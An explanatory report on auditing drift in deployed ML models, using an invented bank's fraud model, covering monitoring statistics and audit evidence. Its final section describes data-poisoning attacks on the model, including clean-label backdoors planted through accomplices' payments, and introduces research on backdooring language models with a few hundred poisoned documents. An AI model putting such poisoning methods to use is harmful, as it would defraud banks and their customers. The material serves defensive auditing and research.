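| | Binding in December 2026? | What an auditor can check | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Not yet | Measured accuracy against declared accuracy; logs; monitoring plan | How accurate, robust or secure is enough |
| prEN 18282 | No, a draft | Whether the provider documented threats, measures and tests | When an alternative measure is justified |
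| EN 304 223 | Only through a contract or policy | Whether plans, records and tests exist | Which attacks a system must withstand |
| US bank guidance | No | Whether the bank follows its own policy | Which practices suit which bank |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only through a contract, policy or certification | Whether the management process exists and runs | How well any model performs |

The AI Act, the draft standard and the bank guidance set no general pass mark and use the word "appropriate" instead. Article 15 of the AI Act does require providers to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 adds the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested the systems. The auditor can check a system against these declared levels, but the provider chooses them.

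Supporters of numerical thresholds can point to that conflict of interest. Improving a model costs the provider money, and a low declared level is easy to meet. Nolte and colleagues quote the impact assessment in which the Commission justified the rules on accuracy and robustness by the need to make "substandard operators" improve. Those operators are also the most likely to declare a low level. Without a common minimum, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same screening model is appropriate, and neither would be clearly wrong.

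One argument against thresholds is that the same figure means different things in different settings. The invented bank's model would meet a legal minimum of 40% precision when 1% of payments are fraudulent, but not when 0.1% are. Recall does not depend on the share of fraudulent payments, but missing a fifth of frauds is less serious than missing a fifth of tumours.

Chance also affects whether a model passes. Suppose a rule requires a fraud model to catch at least 80 of 100 randomly chosen frauds. A model whose true recall is exactly 80% would fail about 44% of the time, while one with a true recall of 75% would pass about 15% of the time. A threshold is therefore of little use without a sample size and a margin for error. If the bank tests 2,000 frauds and sets the threshold at 78%, the model with 80% recall fails about once in 80 tests, and the model with 75% recall passes about once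 in 1,000.

These are good arguments against writing one number into a law that covers medical devices, recruitment and policing, but they are weaker against numbers that an owner sets for a single system. Before it sees how the model performs, the bank can fix the measure, the test data, the sample size and the lowest acceptable result, and record its reasons. The auditor can then assess the design of the check, by judging whether that minimum is defensible given the harm a missed fraud causes, and its operation, by confirming whether the bank applied it every month. The Commission could make such figures easier to compare without imposing a minimum, because Article 15 already requires it to encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods.

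This approach is workable now for drift. For attacks, a figure such as "95% of crafted inputs detected" depends on which inputs the testers tried, and a provider could train its model on those inputs. An owner can still set a minimum for named attacks, stating the number of attempts and the attacker's level of knowledge. But the calculation with 2,000 frauds has no equivalent for attacks, because it assumes a random sample and attackers do not choose their inputs at random.

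## Why does a model get worse when nobody has changed it?

If a model's parameters stay fixed and its accuracy falls, either the cases it receives have changed or the organisation now records them differently. Statisticians describe the cases with a joint distribution, p(x, y), the probability that input x occurs together with outcome y. For the card-fraud model, x is everything the bank knows about a payment when the model scores it, and y is whether the payment is fraudulent.

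### Three kinds of drift

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x)

p(x, y) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(x) describes how common each kind of input is, and p(y) how common each outcome is. The factor p(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given the input, such as the chance that a €900 payment to a foreign electronics shop at 3 a.m. is fraudulent. The factor p(x|y) describes how common each kind of input is for a given outcome, such as what fraudulent or honest payments tend to look like.

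In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. More customers pay abroad in August, but any given foreign payment is as likely to be fraudulent as it was in May. A model that estimated p(y|x) perfectly would need no correction. A real model is often less accurate on inputs that were rare in its training data, and in August those inputs make up a larger share of the total.

In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. More of a doctor's patients have flu in winter, though flu causes the same symptoms all year. A cough is therefore stronger evidence of flu in winter than in July, so p(y|x) changes too.

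In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes, p(y|x), changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there were vaccines. Once most people had been vaccinated, it would dangerously overestimate the risk. Whether this counts as concept drift depends on the model's inputs, however. If they included vaccination status, the same event would be a covariate shift, towards a type of patient missing from the training data.

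Definitions of drift vary between papers. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) uses "data drift" for a change in the input distribution p(x) alone, while *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses "concept drift" for changes in the inputs, the outcomes or both. An auditor who reads "no concept drift" in a vendor's report should ask which definition the vendor used.

### Two changes in card fraud

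Suppose fraud falls from 1% to 0.5% of payments, while fraudulent and honest payments each look as they did before. Recall and the false-positive rate depend only on p(x|y), so they stay at 80% and 1%. Let π be the share of payments that are fraudulent. Then:

precision = 0.8π / (0.8π + 0.01(1 − π))

With π = 0.01, this gives 0.0080 / 0.0179, or about 45%. With π = 0.005, it gives 0.0040 / 0.01395, or about 29%. The model separates fraud from honest payments as well as before, but more than seven in ten of the customers it flags are now honest. The bank may want to raise the threshold, but it has no reason to think the model itself has deteriorated.

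Suppose instead that fraud stays at 1% but criminals switch to a method the model recognises less well, so that recall falls to 60%. About 2,000 payments that would once have looked suspicious now look ordinary. They make up 0.2% of the month's payments, so the change in the inputs would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

| | Before | Label shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
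| Fraudulent payments | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Frauds caught | 8,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Frauds missed | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Honest payments flagged | 9,900 | 9,950 | 9,900 |
| All flags | 17,900 | 13,950 | 15,900 |
| Precision | 45% | 29% | 38% |

The bank knows the number of flags immediately, and it learns the precision soon afterwards if investigators phone the customers. Both figures look worse under label shift than under concept drift, even though the bank is missing half as many frauds as before under label shift and twice as many under concept drift. The bank learns of the missed frauds only through disputes, up to 60 days later.

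### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) classifies concept drift by timing. Drift can be abrupt, as when a fraud method changes overnight; gradual, as when customers' preferences shift over weeks; or recurring, as with seasons and weekends. A yearly test in January would not catch a sudden change in February until the following January. Even monthly tests can miss gradual change if staff compare each month only with the one before.

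Seasonal change affects how much history a model needs. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained the same neural network on a full year of weather data and on just three months. With three months of data, its errors rose and fell more regularly over the year and reached higher peaks. They also found yearly cycles in the errors of models that predicted flight delays and patients' waiting times, although the original data showed no sign of seasons. A bank that retrains only on its most recent months could have the same problem every December.

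### When a model shapes its own data

Customers don't dispute blocked payments, which causes trouble when the bank retrains its model. Suppose the bank blocks all 17,900 flagged payments in a month and investigates none of them. It must still decide what to do with them at the next retraining, and each simple choice distorts the data:

- If the bank counts them all as fraud, the training data contain 19,900 "frauds", of which 9,900 are honest payments. The next model learns to repeat the old one's false alarms.
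- If it counts them as honest because nobody disputed them, 8,000 of the month's 10,000 frauds carry the wrong label.
- If it leaves them out, only the 2,000 missed frauds remain. The next model sees few examples of the fraud that the old one caught, and may stop catching it until disputes bring the examples back.

Each of these choices creates a feedback loop. Investigators break the loop for the payments they check by phone. An auditor should therefore ask what share of blocked payments the investigators checked and how the bank labelled the rest.

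Lenders' data have a similar gap. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) uses data on 1.35 million American consumer loans, but only loans that the lender granted. Nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Accuracy measured on such data applies to approved borrowers, and it can change when the lender tightens its rules, even if the public's finances stay the same.

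In medicine, a feedback loop can make a useful model look worse. If a model warns that a patient may die, and the warning leads doctors to treat the patient, who then recovers, the warning counts as a false alarm. A fall in precision after staff begin to act on a model's warnings is therefore weak evidence of drift.

### Faults that look like drift

Some apparent drift comes from errors inside the organisation. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, distinguishes natural drift, caused by events such as changes in a market, from "unnatural" drift, caused by broken pipelines or mismatched schemas. In one example, a website uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and the recorded page visits of younger users suddenly drop. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineers can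 wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, they should retrain the model. If a schema has changed without warning, they should repair the feed.

An alert on page visits alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The distinction matters because a model retrained on faulty data adapts to the fault and will be wrong again once someone repairs the feed. Auditors can trace a sample of inputs back to their source. If a shop charged €45.00 and the model received 4,500, the feed is at fault. If the values match, the change happened earlier, either in the world or in how people record it.

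A change in how data is recorded can harm a model as much as a change in the world. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) describes algorithms at BIDMC, an American medical centre, that lost accuracy for both reasons. In 2015 the centre moved to a new version of the international diagnosis codes, which changed how its records captured risk factors for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It later acquired several hospitals, and an influx of suburban patients reduced the algorithms' accuracy again.

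It is hard to predict which changes will matter. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated deploying a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. They measured the model's performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When two hospitals upgraded a blood test for heart damage, the researchers found no shift in the data. When another hospital changed how often it ordered a different heart test, AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. An impact analysis that covered only new equipment and software would have missed this more harmful change.

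### How much do old models lose?

Vela and colleagues tested four types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, flight delays, hospital waits and share prices. They trained each model on a year of data and tested it on later data. Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, which is the most quoted figure on theSubject. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. The combinations were not independent, since 15 of the datasets came from airports and 11 from single stocks. Also, none of the models was in use. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after a year while a simpler regression stayed accurate.

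Vela and colleagues also did not compare the old models with regularly retrained ones. Without that comparison, an auditor cannot tell whether a model has become outdated or the task has become harder for any model.

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) did make such a comparison in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*. They used records from a large American hospital group to predict suicide attempts within a year, and measured how much smaller an older model's lead over chance was than a new model's. For a regression model trained on all the data available at the time, the lead was about 5% smaller after two years and 12% smaller after eight. If the new model had an AUC of 0.80, a 12% loss would put the older one at about 0.76. A model trained on a single year's data lost more than 17% after eight years. The period included both the change of diagnosis codes and the pandemic.

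Intensive-care data from Hong Kong show a smaller loss. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on patients admitted in 2018. The model trained on 2008 data reached an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data, so the older model's lead over chance (0.5) was about 7% smaller. The best model, at 0.881, was trained on 2013 data, so newer data were not always better.

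Credit models appear to lose more. Rahman and Tabassum froze one model before 2010 and retrained another every year. From 2010 to 2018, the frozen model's AUC averaged 0.608 and the retrained model's averaged 0.661, so the frozen model's margin over chance (0.5) was about a third smaller. Drift may not explain the whole gap. The data begin in 2007, when the lender was new, so the frozen model presumably had far fewer loans to learn from.

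The evidence on fraud is more reassuring, though it rests on one public dataset of about 590,000 payments. Dasari compared the dataset's two halves and found that 190 of 428 input features had shifted, but performance did not consistently fall. Ozechi divided the later payments into four periods and found that 54% to 70% of features had shifted in each, while the fraud rate varied between 3.1% and 4.3%. A model trained on fraud labels lost no significant accuracy. The number of shifted features is a poor measure of harm, because even small shifts are statistically significant in samples this large.

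Ozechi also tested a model that flags unusual payments without using fraud labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last. But the best retrained version scored only 0.22 in the last period, so most of the fall was not due to the model's age, and a bank would have gained little by retraining more often.

It can be hard to tell from a drop in AUC how many more errors a model will make in practice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) estimates that a sepsis model trained on data from 2008 to 2010 and used from 2017 to 2019 would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms per 100 intensive-care patients than it did originally. AUC also doesn't measure whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. In a Polish intensive-care registry, *Temporal Heterogeneity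 of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that a model still ranked later patients well, but its overall predicted risk no longer matched the observed death rate.

Most of this evidence comes from stored research data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that performance may differ in live use, where some data arrive later or in another form. An important exception is *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), which reports drift in the performance of a risk model in national use, based on records of 7.2 million American veterans. An auditor would not have seen a problem by checking only the veterans' average age, which stayed at about 62, and their average number of recorded illnesses, which stayed between 2.1 and 2.2.

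### The sepsis alerts of 2020

Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, a medical-records company, to warn staff of possible sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* reports on a study of 24 hospitals in the three weeks after each one's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43% while patient numbers fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after complaints that there were too many.

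These counts do not show that the model had become less accurate. The researchers noted that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*. More of those patients may have needed an alert. To find out, an auditor would need the outcomes of patients with and without alerts. But even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff, so a hospital should set a limit on the number of alerts as well as a minimum accuracy.

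Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Performance differed widely between institutions, precision was low, and the model produced many alerts. A hospital therefore cannot take another hospital's results as evidence that the model works on its own patients.

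## What evidence shows that drift is caught in time?

Staff at the University of Michigan noticed the surge in sepsis alerts because the alerts kept interrupting them. A model that misses a fraud raises no alert, so its owner needs a monitoring control, in which software regularly compares current data or results with a baseline and staff investigate when the difference passes an alarm level. An auditor must find out which changes the software can detect and whether staff learn of them soon enough to limit the harm.

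### The population stability index

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, describe the population stability index (PSI) as the most widely used measure of such changes in credit risk. To calculate it, staff divide a variable, such as income or the model's score, into ranges called bins. If e is a bin's share of the baseline records and a is its share of the current ones, then:

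PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

No term can be negative, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign. Suppose a lender's model sorts applicants into four risk groups:

| Risk group | Baseline share (e) | Current share (a) | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| Low | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| High | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.060 |

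By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 warrants investigation, and a higher value means a significant change that may require a new model. The lender's PSI of 0.06 would therefore count as little change. But if loan officers review every high-risk application by hand, their workload has risen by half.

### Where the alarm levels come from

Potgieter and colleagues trace the name of the population stability index (PSI) and both its alarm levels to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. Lewis gave the levels in an example, without a statistical test, and did not link them to the number of records or to a defined size of shift. In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) finds no justification for them in statistical theory. The levels rest mainly on custom, but a high PSI may lead to an internal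 investigation at a bank or an audit by the Federal Reserve, as Yurdakul (2018) notes in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*.

The fixed PSI levels are most misleading for small samples, because two samples from the same population never match exactly. With B bins, N baseline records and M current records, chance alone gives an average PSI of about (B − 1)(1/N + 1/M). *Enhancing Reliability in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to set an alarm level. With ten bins and 200 records on each side, the average is 9 × (1/200 + 1/200) = 0.09, and roughly a third of comparisons would exceed 0.1 even if the population had not changed. With 10,000 records on each side, the average falls to 0.0018.

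The auditor therefore can't interpret the lender's 0.06 without knowing the sample sizes. With 100 applicants in each sample, 0.06 is the average value that chance alone would produce, but with 10,000 in each, it is a hundred times the average expected from chance.

Ba describes a better-founded rule. Staff multiply the PSI by NM/(N + M), where N and M are the numbers of records in the two samples. They compare the result with the distribution expected by chance, which is chi-squared with B − 1 degrees of freedom for B bins. If staff use ten bins and accept false alarms 5% of the time, the PSI alarm level is 0.17 with 200 records in each sample and 0.0034 with 10,000. This fixes the problem with small samples, but with large samples, such as a bank's million payments a month, it would raise alarms for changes too small to matter.

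Potgieter and colleagues propose that the owner decide how large a shift it can tolerate in any one group, then set the alarm level to match. The idea is sound, but the formula they recommend makes the tolerance shrink as the sample grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 groups of 500, a shift of about 15 borrowers per group is enough to require closer monitoring. An owner would do better to base the tolerance on the harm a shift could cause, then collect enough records that chance alone rarely causes a larger shift.

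### When the index stays at zero

Pure concept drift does not change the distribution of inputs. Suppose thieves move from electronics shops to supermarkets, and an equal number of honest customers move the other way. Every bin keeps its share of payments, so a = e, ln(a/e) = 0 and the PSI is zero apart from chance. A PSI calculated on the model's scores would not detect the drift either, because the model computes the scores from the same unchanged inputs. Collecting more records would not help, and the same limit applies to any test that uses only inputs and scores.

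### Other tests for change

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every possible value, it compares the share of baseline records at or below that value with the share of current records, then reports the largest gap. For a continuous variable such as payment amount, a gap of about 14 percentage points is significant at the 5% level with 200 records in each set, but 0.2 points is enough with a million in each. Chen and colleagues at the job site Indeed compared successive versions of a recommendation model and found a significant KS result in all eight comparisons, including one with a gap of only 1.1 points.

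Another method is to train a classifier to tell baseline records from current ones. If its AUC on records it has not seen is close to 0.5, it cannot distinguish them. Unlike a test on one variable at a time, a classifier can detect a change in how variables combine, such as large payments moving from weekdays to weekends. It can also find differences that don't matter, such as a payment number that rises over time, which would let it separate old records from new almost perfectly.

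Some methods estimate accuracy without labels. If a model's scores are reliable probabilities, 100 payments with a score of 0.3 should include about 30 frauds. Adding up the scores of all payments gives the expected number of frauds, and adding up the scores of flagged payments gives the expected number caught. Dividing the number caught by the total gives the estimated recall. This can work when only the mix of inputs changes, but it fails under concept drift because the scores are no longer reliable. In the earlier example, where concept drift cut recall to 60%, the estimate would still be about 78% if the average scores of flagged and unflagged payments stayed the same.

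*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared several of these tests on a public dataset of about 30,000 people's incomes. In the first experiment, Singh drew a batch of records from the unchanged data on each of 30 simulated days, so every alarm was false. With an alarm level of 0.2, PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12 days with batches of 150 and on none with batches of 300. The KS test never averaged more than 0.4 false alarms in 30 days, fewer than its nominal 5% error rate would predict, so a bank should measure the false-alarm rate on its own data.

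In the second experiment, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years. At best, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift and the classifier on 46%. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), detected almost nothing with its default settings. This comparison favours the KS test, because Singh changed only one variable and the KS test examines variables one at a time. Singh also did not measure whether the shift made any model less accurate.

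Monitoring more variables produces more false alarms. A bank that tests 400 stable variables daily at the 5% level would get about 20 false alarms a day. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Singh reports that it reduces false alarms but also misses more real drift, although the paper's detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without it. Ba recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It is less strict than Bonferroni, so it misses less real drift.

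### What ground truth costs

Ground truth is the strongest evidence because it shows directly whether the model's predictions are still right. To estimate a recall of about p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a bank needs this many confirmed frauds:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a recall near 80% with a margin of 5 percentage points, the bank needs n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 fraudulent payments. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, it would have to check about 24,600 randomly chosen payments to find that many. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 4,100 hours, more than two years of one person's work. If 0.1% were fraudulent, the bank would need about 246,000 checks.

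A bank whose investigators already check every flagged payment knows how many frauds the model caught, and only has to estimate how many it missed. The estimate still requires checking about 19,300 randomly chosen payments that the model let through, because so few of them are fraudulent.

Waiting for disputes is cheaper but slower. Once all disputes are in and investigators have settled which blocked payments were fraudulent, the bank has about 10,000 confirmed frauds for the month and can estimate recall to within one percentage point. This assumes that customers notice and report the frauds. But the last disputes about March payments would not arrive until 30 May. If recall had fallen to 60% on 1 March, the bank would by then have missed about 6,000 more frauds than usual.

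The bank can get an earlier warning by comparing how many disputes it has received about each month's payments by the same day of the following month. Suppose it had received 1,400 disputes about February payments by 10 March, and has received 2,800 about March payments by 10 April. It does not know March's recall yet, but it has good reason to investigate. The comparison would mislead if customers had merely started to report fraud sooner, for example because of a new button in the bank's app.

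An overall figure can also hide a failure in one group of customers, a problem that Leest and colleagues list among the main difficulties of monitoring. To measure recall to within 5 percentage points in each of ten groups, the bank needs about 2,460 confirmed frauds in total.

### Evidence that the design is sound

The auditor first needs a dated baseline, with a record of its data and the model it belongs to. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that compares recent scores with a frozen baseline, so the baseline cannot drift along with the data. If the lender's applicants had changed in ten equal monthly steps, comparing each month with the one before would give a PSI of about 0.0006 every time, whereas comparing the final month with the original baseline would give 0.06. A bank that retrains every month needs a new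 baseline for each model, but it should also keep an old one to reveal slow change.

The alarm levels need written reasons. Leest and colleagues report that engineers typically set monitoring rules by their own judgement and often record them only in chat messages or personal notes. The company Indeed based its levels on the 90th and 99th percentiles of the values it had measured when comparing earlier versions of its model, which an auditor can check. But if the earlier versions were unstable, the levels will be too high.

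The design also needs to name an owner with the authority to withdraw or retrain the model, name a deputy, and set a maximum time from the start of harmful drift to a decision. Without that limit, the auditor cannot judge whether drift was caught in time.

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) gives a worked example of a drift control. An invented company forecasts a shop's sales for the coming week and checks daily that the population stability index (PSI) is no higher than 0.20. A report dated 7 August records a PSI of 0.27 and three consecutive days above the limit. The report links to the evidence file and sets a deadline of 15 August for retraining the model on recent data and updating how the system scales its inputs. The company keeps the evidence for a year.

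An auditor could trace this alarm from the measurement to the planned repair, but the company justifies the 0.20 threshold only by citing customary levels and does not give the number of bins or records. The example makes teams responsible but names no person. It also does not show whether the forecasts had worsened or whether anyone ruled out a faulty data feed before choosing to retrain. The deadline is ten days after the first breach, so the shop could have ordered at least a week's stock using forecasts from a model already suspected of drift.

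### Evidence that the control worked

ETSI lists records from the audited period that can serve as evidence, including log files, the parameters of the deployed model, inference data, performance figures, incident reports and change logs. The table shows how an auditor could use the records of a drift control.

| Record | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Alert log | Whether the monitor ran on every scheduled day | No alerts all year, and no proof that the monitor was running |
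| Tickets | Who investigated, what they found and how long it took | Hundreds of alerts closed within minutes with the same comment |
| Retraining approvals | Which alert led to the retraining, and how the new model performed on held-out data | Approval dated after release |
| Outcome reports | Whether staff updated recall as late labels arrived | A recall figure for March that nobody revised after 31 March |

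An auditor who samples only alerts cannot find missing ones. The auditor should also recalculate the index for every month from the stored baseline and inference logs, and look for values above the alarm level that have no ticket.

Recalculation can also reveal errors in the method. Ba warns against using the formula for a fixed, known baseline when the baseline is itself a sample. With five bins and two samples of equal size, this mistake raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 31%. The PSI is also undefined if a bin has no records in one of the two samples, and some companies set that term to zero. If a type of merchant that was absent from the baseline appears, this workaround removes the change that the monitor should report.

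An auditor can test the whole control by planting a shift in the data. The auditor copies a month of payments, changes the copy in a known way and runs it through a separate copy of the monitoring system, so that the altered records cannot reach the live model or its next training set. One version might contain amounts in cents instead of euros, and another might contain a gradual increase in customers' ages like Singh's. The monitor should raise an alarm, and a ticket should reach the named owner. The auditor should also run unaltered data, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would pass the first test.

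The planted shift should be the same size as the smallest change the owner has said the monitor must detect. A single detection proves little, but if the monitor detects 20 out of 20 different shifts of that size, the auditor can be 95% confident that it detects at least 86% of shifts like them.

To test whether the bank would detect concept drift, the auditor can leave the inputs unchanged and alter the recorded outcomes so that recall falls to 60%. The population stability index (PSI) should not move, but the check based on ground truth should raise an alarm. If the check doesn't, the bank has no working control against concept drift, however good its input monitoring is.

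### What EN 304 223 asks for

EN 304 223, the European security standard for AI, requires operators to log system and user actions (provision 5.4.2-1). It recommends that they analyse the logs to check that models "continue to produce desired outputs" and to detect unexpected behaviour, and it gives drift as a possible cause of such behaviour (5.4.2-2). It also recommends that operators and developers monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security (5.4.2-4).

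An operator can therefore meet the standard's requirements without analysing its logs for drift. The required logs may not contain the data needed to detect drift, because they are meant to support security compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. An auditor could not recalculate a PSI from a log of who used the system and when. If the bank's own policy makes the two recommendations mandatory, the auditor can test compliance with 5.4.2-2 using the alert log and tickets, and with 5.4.2-4 using a dated series of recall figures. Lost recall in a fraud model plainly affects security, but worse sales forecasts probably do not, so 5.4.2-4 would not cover them.

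In a guide to these provisions, ETSI (2025) suggests that the operator of a fraud model set an alert for an unusually high number of flagged payments. The operator also needs an alert for an unusually low number to catch changes like the earlier one in criminals' methods, which reduced the number of flags.

For 5.4.2-4, the guide accepts "no action taken" for a chatbot because its operator does not train the model on users' prompts. That makes sense if the concern is that users might corrupt the model through their prompts, but drift is still a concern because a model that never learns from new data cannot adapt when customers start asking about a new product. Elsewhere in the guide, ETSI suggests tracking how often the chatbot's users need a human, since a rising rate can reveal gradual decline.

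### Systems with no single right answer

When an assistant writes replies to customers, a company can measure whether the questions, the answers or their consequences have changed. It cannot calculate the assistant's recall, because many different replies may be acceptable.

To check whether the questions have changed, software can convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* applies MMD to such embeddings. MMD measures how much more similar texts are within each set (old or new) than across the two. A high value means that the questions have changed, but the answers may be no worse. MMD missed almost all of the planted drift in Singh's experiment, so an auditor should test it by planting a shift, such as conversations about a product that did not exist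 when the company set the baseline.

To check the system's answers, the company can regularly ask it a fixed set of questions whose correct content is known. ETSI's guide suggests comparing outputs with trusted datasets by similarity of meaning and having people check facts periodically. Because the questions stay the same, a lasting change in the results points to a change in the model, its instructions or the documents it searches. The company should ask each question several times because the answers can vary between runs. A fixed set cannot reveal a change in what customers ask, so the company also needs to review a random sample of recent conversations. If people judge 90% of 300 sampled answers acceptable, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, which is too wide to confirm a fall of two points.

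Consequences take less work to count but are easier to misread. The share of conversations that end with a human agent may rise because the assistant has become worse or because customers have harder problems. It may fall because the company has made the button for reaching an agent harder to find.

Even when an answer has no single correct wording, some of its properties can be checked against a clear standard. In a second example in its 2026 specification, ETSI describes an assistant that summarises support tickets and must not reveal personal data. A scanner checks outputs and logs for names, email addresses and phone numbers every week and whenever the company deploys a new version. It finds personal data in 0.3% of the outputs and logs, below the limit of 0.5%. But if the scanner finds only half of all leaks and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.6%, which exceeds the limit.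 The auditor should therefore plant known personal data in test records and measure how much of it the scanner finds.

The same problem arises when a company uses a second language model to grade the assistant's answers. ETSI requires the assessment of measurement uncertainty to cover any AI in the testing tool. If the supplier updates the grading model, the grades may change even though the assistant has not. To tell a change in the grading model from a change in the assistant, the company can keep a set of old answers that people have graded and have the grading model grade them again at every check. If its grades for those answers change, the grading model has drifted.

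## How can training data be poisoned, and how little does it take?

A drift monitor is most likely to detect a change that affects many cases. An attacker who poisons training data may want to change the model's behaviour in only a few cases, or to hide a behaviour in it for later use. The amount of bad data they need depends largely on which of these they want.

### What a poisoner may want

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies data poisoning by its aim. Availability poisoning degrades a model's performance on all inputs and ideally, for the attacker, makes it unusable. Targeted poisoning causes errors on a small set of inputs that the attacker chooses. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

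The invented bank's fraud model is open to all three because it learns from customers' disputes. A gang with many accounts could attempt availability poisoning by disputing honest payments of every kind. The bank sees about 10,000 real frauds a month, so 5,000 false disputes would make a third of its fraud labels wrong. The next model would probably flag more honest customers, and the bank might then raise its threshold and let more fraud through. Vassilev and colleagues note that this method, called label flipping, may need a large percentage of bad examples to cause general damage, and that the damage usually shows in measures such as precision and recall. The bank could still miss this damage if its test set used labels from the same false disputes.

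Targeted poisoning takes less poisoned data. Suppose a dishonest shopkeeper wants the bank to block a rival's customers. The rival receives 2,000 card payments a month, of which 20 are fraudulent. Adding 200 false disputes would raise the rival's apparent fraud rate from 1% to 11%, but they would make up only 2% of the bank's fraud labels. The model may learn to flag payments to the rival while its overall recall and precision hardly change.

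To plant a backdoor, the gang would have accomplices use their own cards to make payments that look suspicious and share some unusual detail. The accomplices never dispute these payments, so the bank records them as honest. If the model learns to treat the detail as a sign of honesty, thieves can add it to payments with stolen cards. The bank's test payments don't contain the detail, so measured recall stays at 80%. An investigator who phoned the accomplices would find nothing wrong, because they did authorise the payments and the labels are correct. Researchers use the term "clean-label poisoning" for attacks that work without control of the labels.

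### Why a few examples can be enough

Suppose the fraud model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability of fraud, p. Let t be 1 if a payment has the unusual detail and 0 if it doesn't, and let v be the weight on t. With y = 1 for fraud and y = 0 for honest payments, the slope of the loss L with respect to v is:

∂L/∂v = Σ (p − y) t

Every payment without the detail has t = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, so even a million ordinary payments have no direct effect on v. Each marked payment with an "honest" label lowers v. If many real frauds had the same detail, they would raise v again, so the attacker needs a detail that is rare in the clean data.

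A neural network uses the same parameters for many inputs, so training on clean data can disturb what it has learned about a trigger. Rarity is also only part of the explanation. *Poisoning the Genome* describes backdoors in two models trained on DNA, where no trigger had a detectable effect until poison made up about 0.35% of the training data. A nullomer, which is a short sequence that does not occur in a given genome, needed the most poison, and the binding site of a common protein needed the least. This may be because a model more readily attaches a new behaviour to a pattern it already recognises.

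### The 250-document study

Developers first pretrain a large language model on a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. In earlier experiments, the attacker poisoned a fixed percentage of this text, often 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

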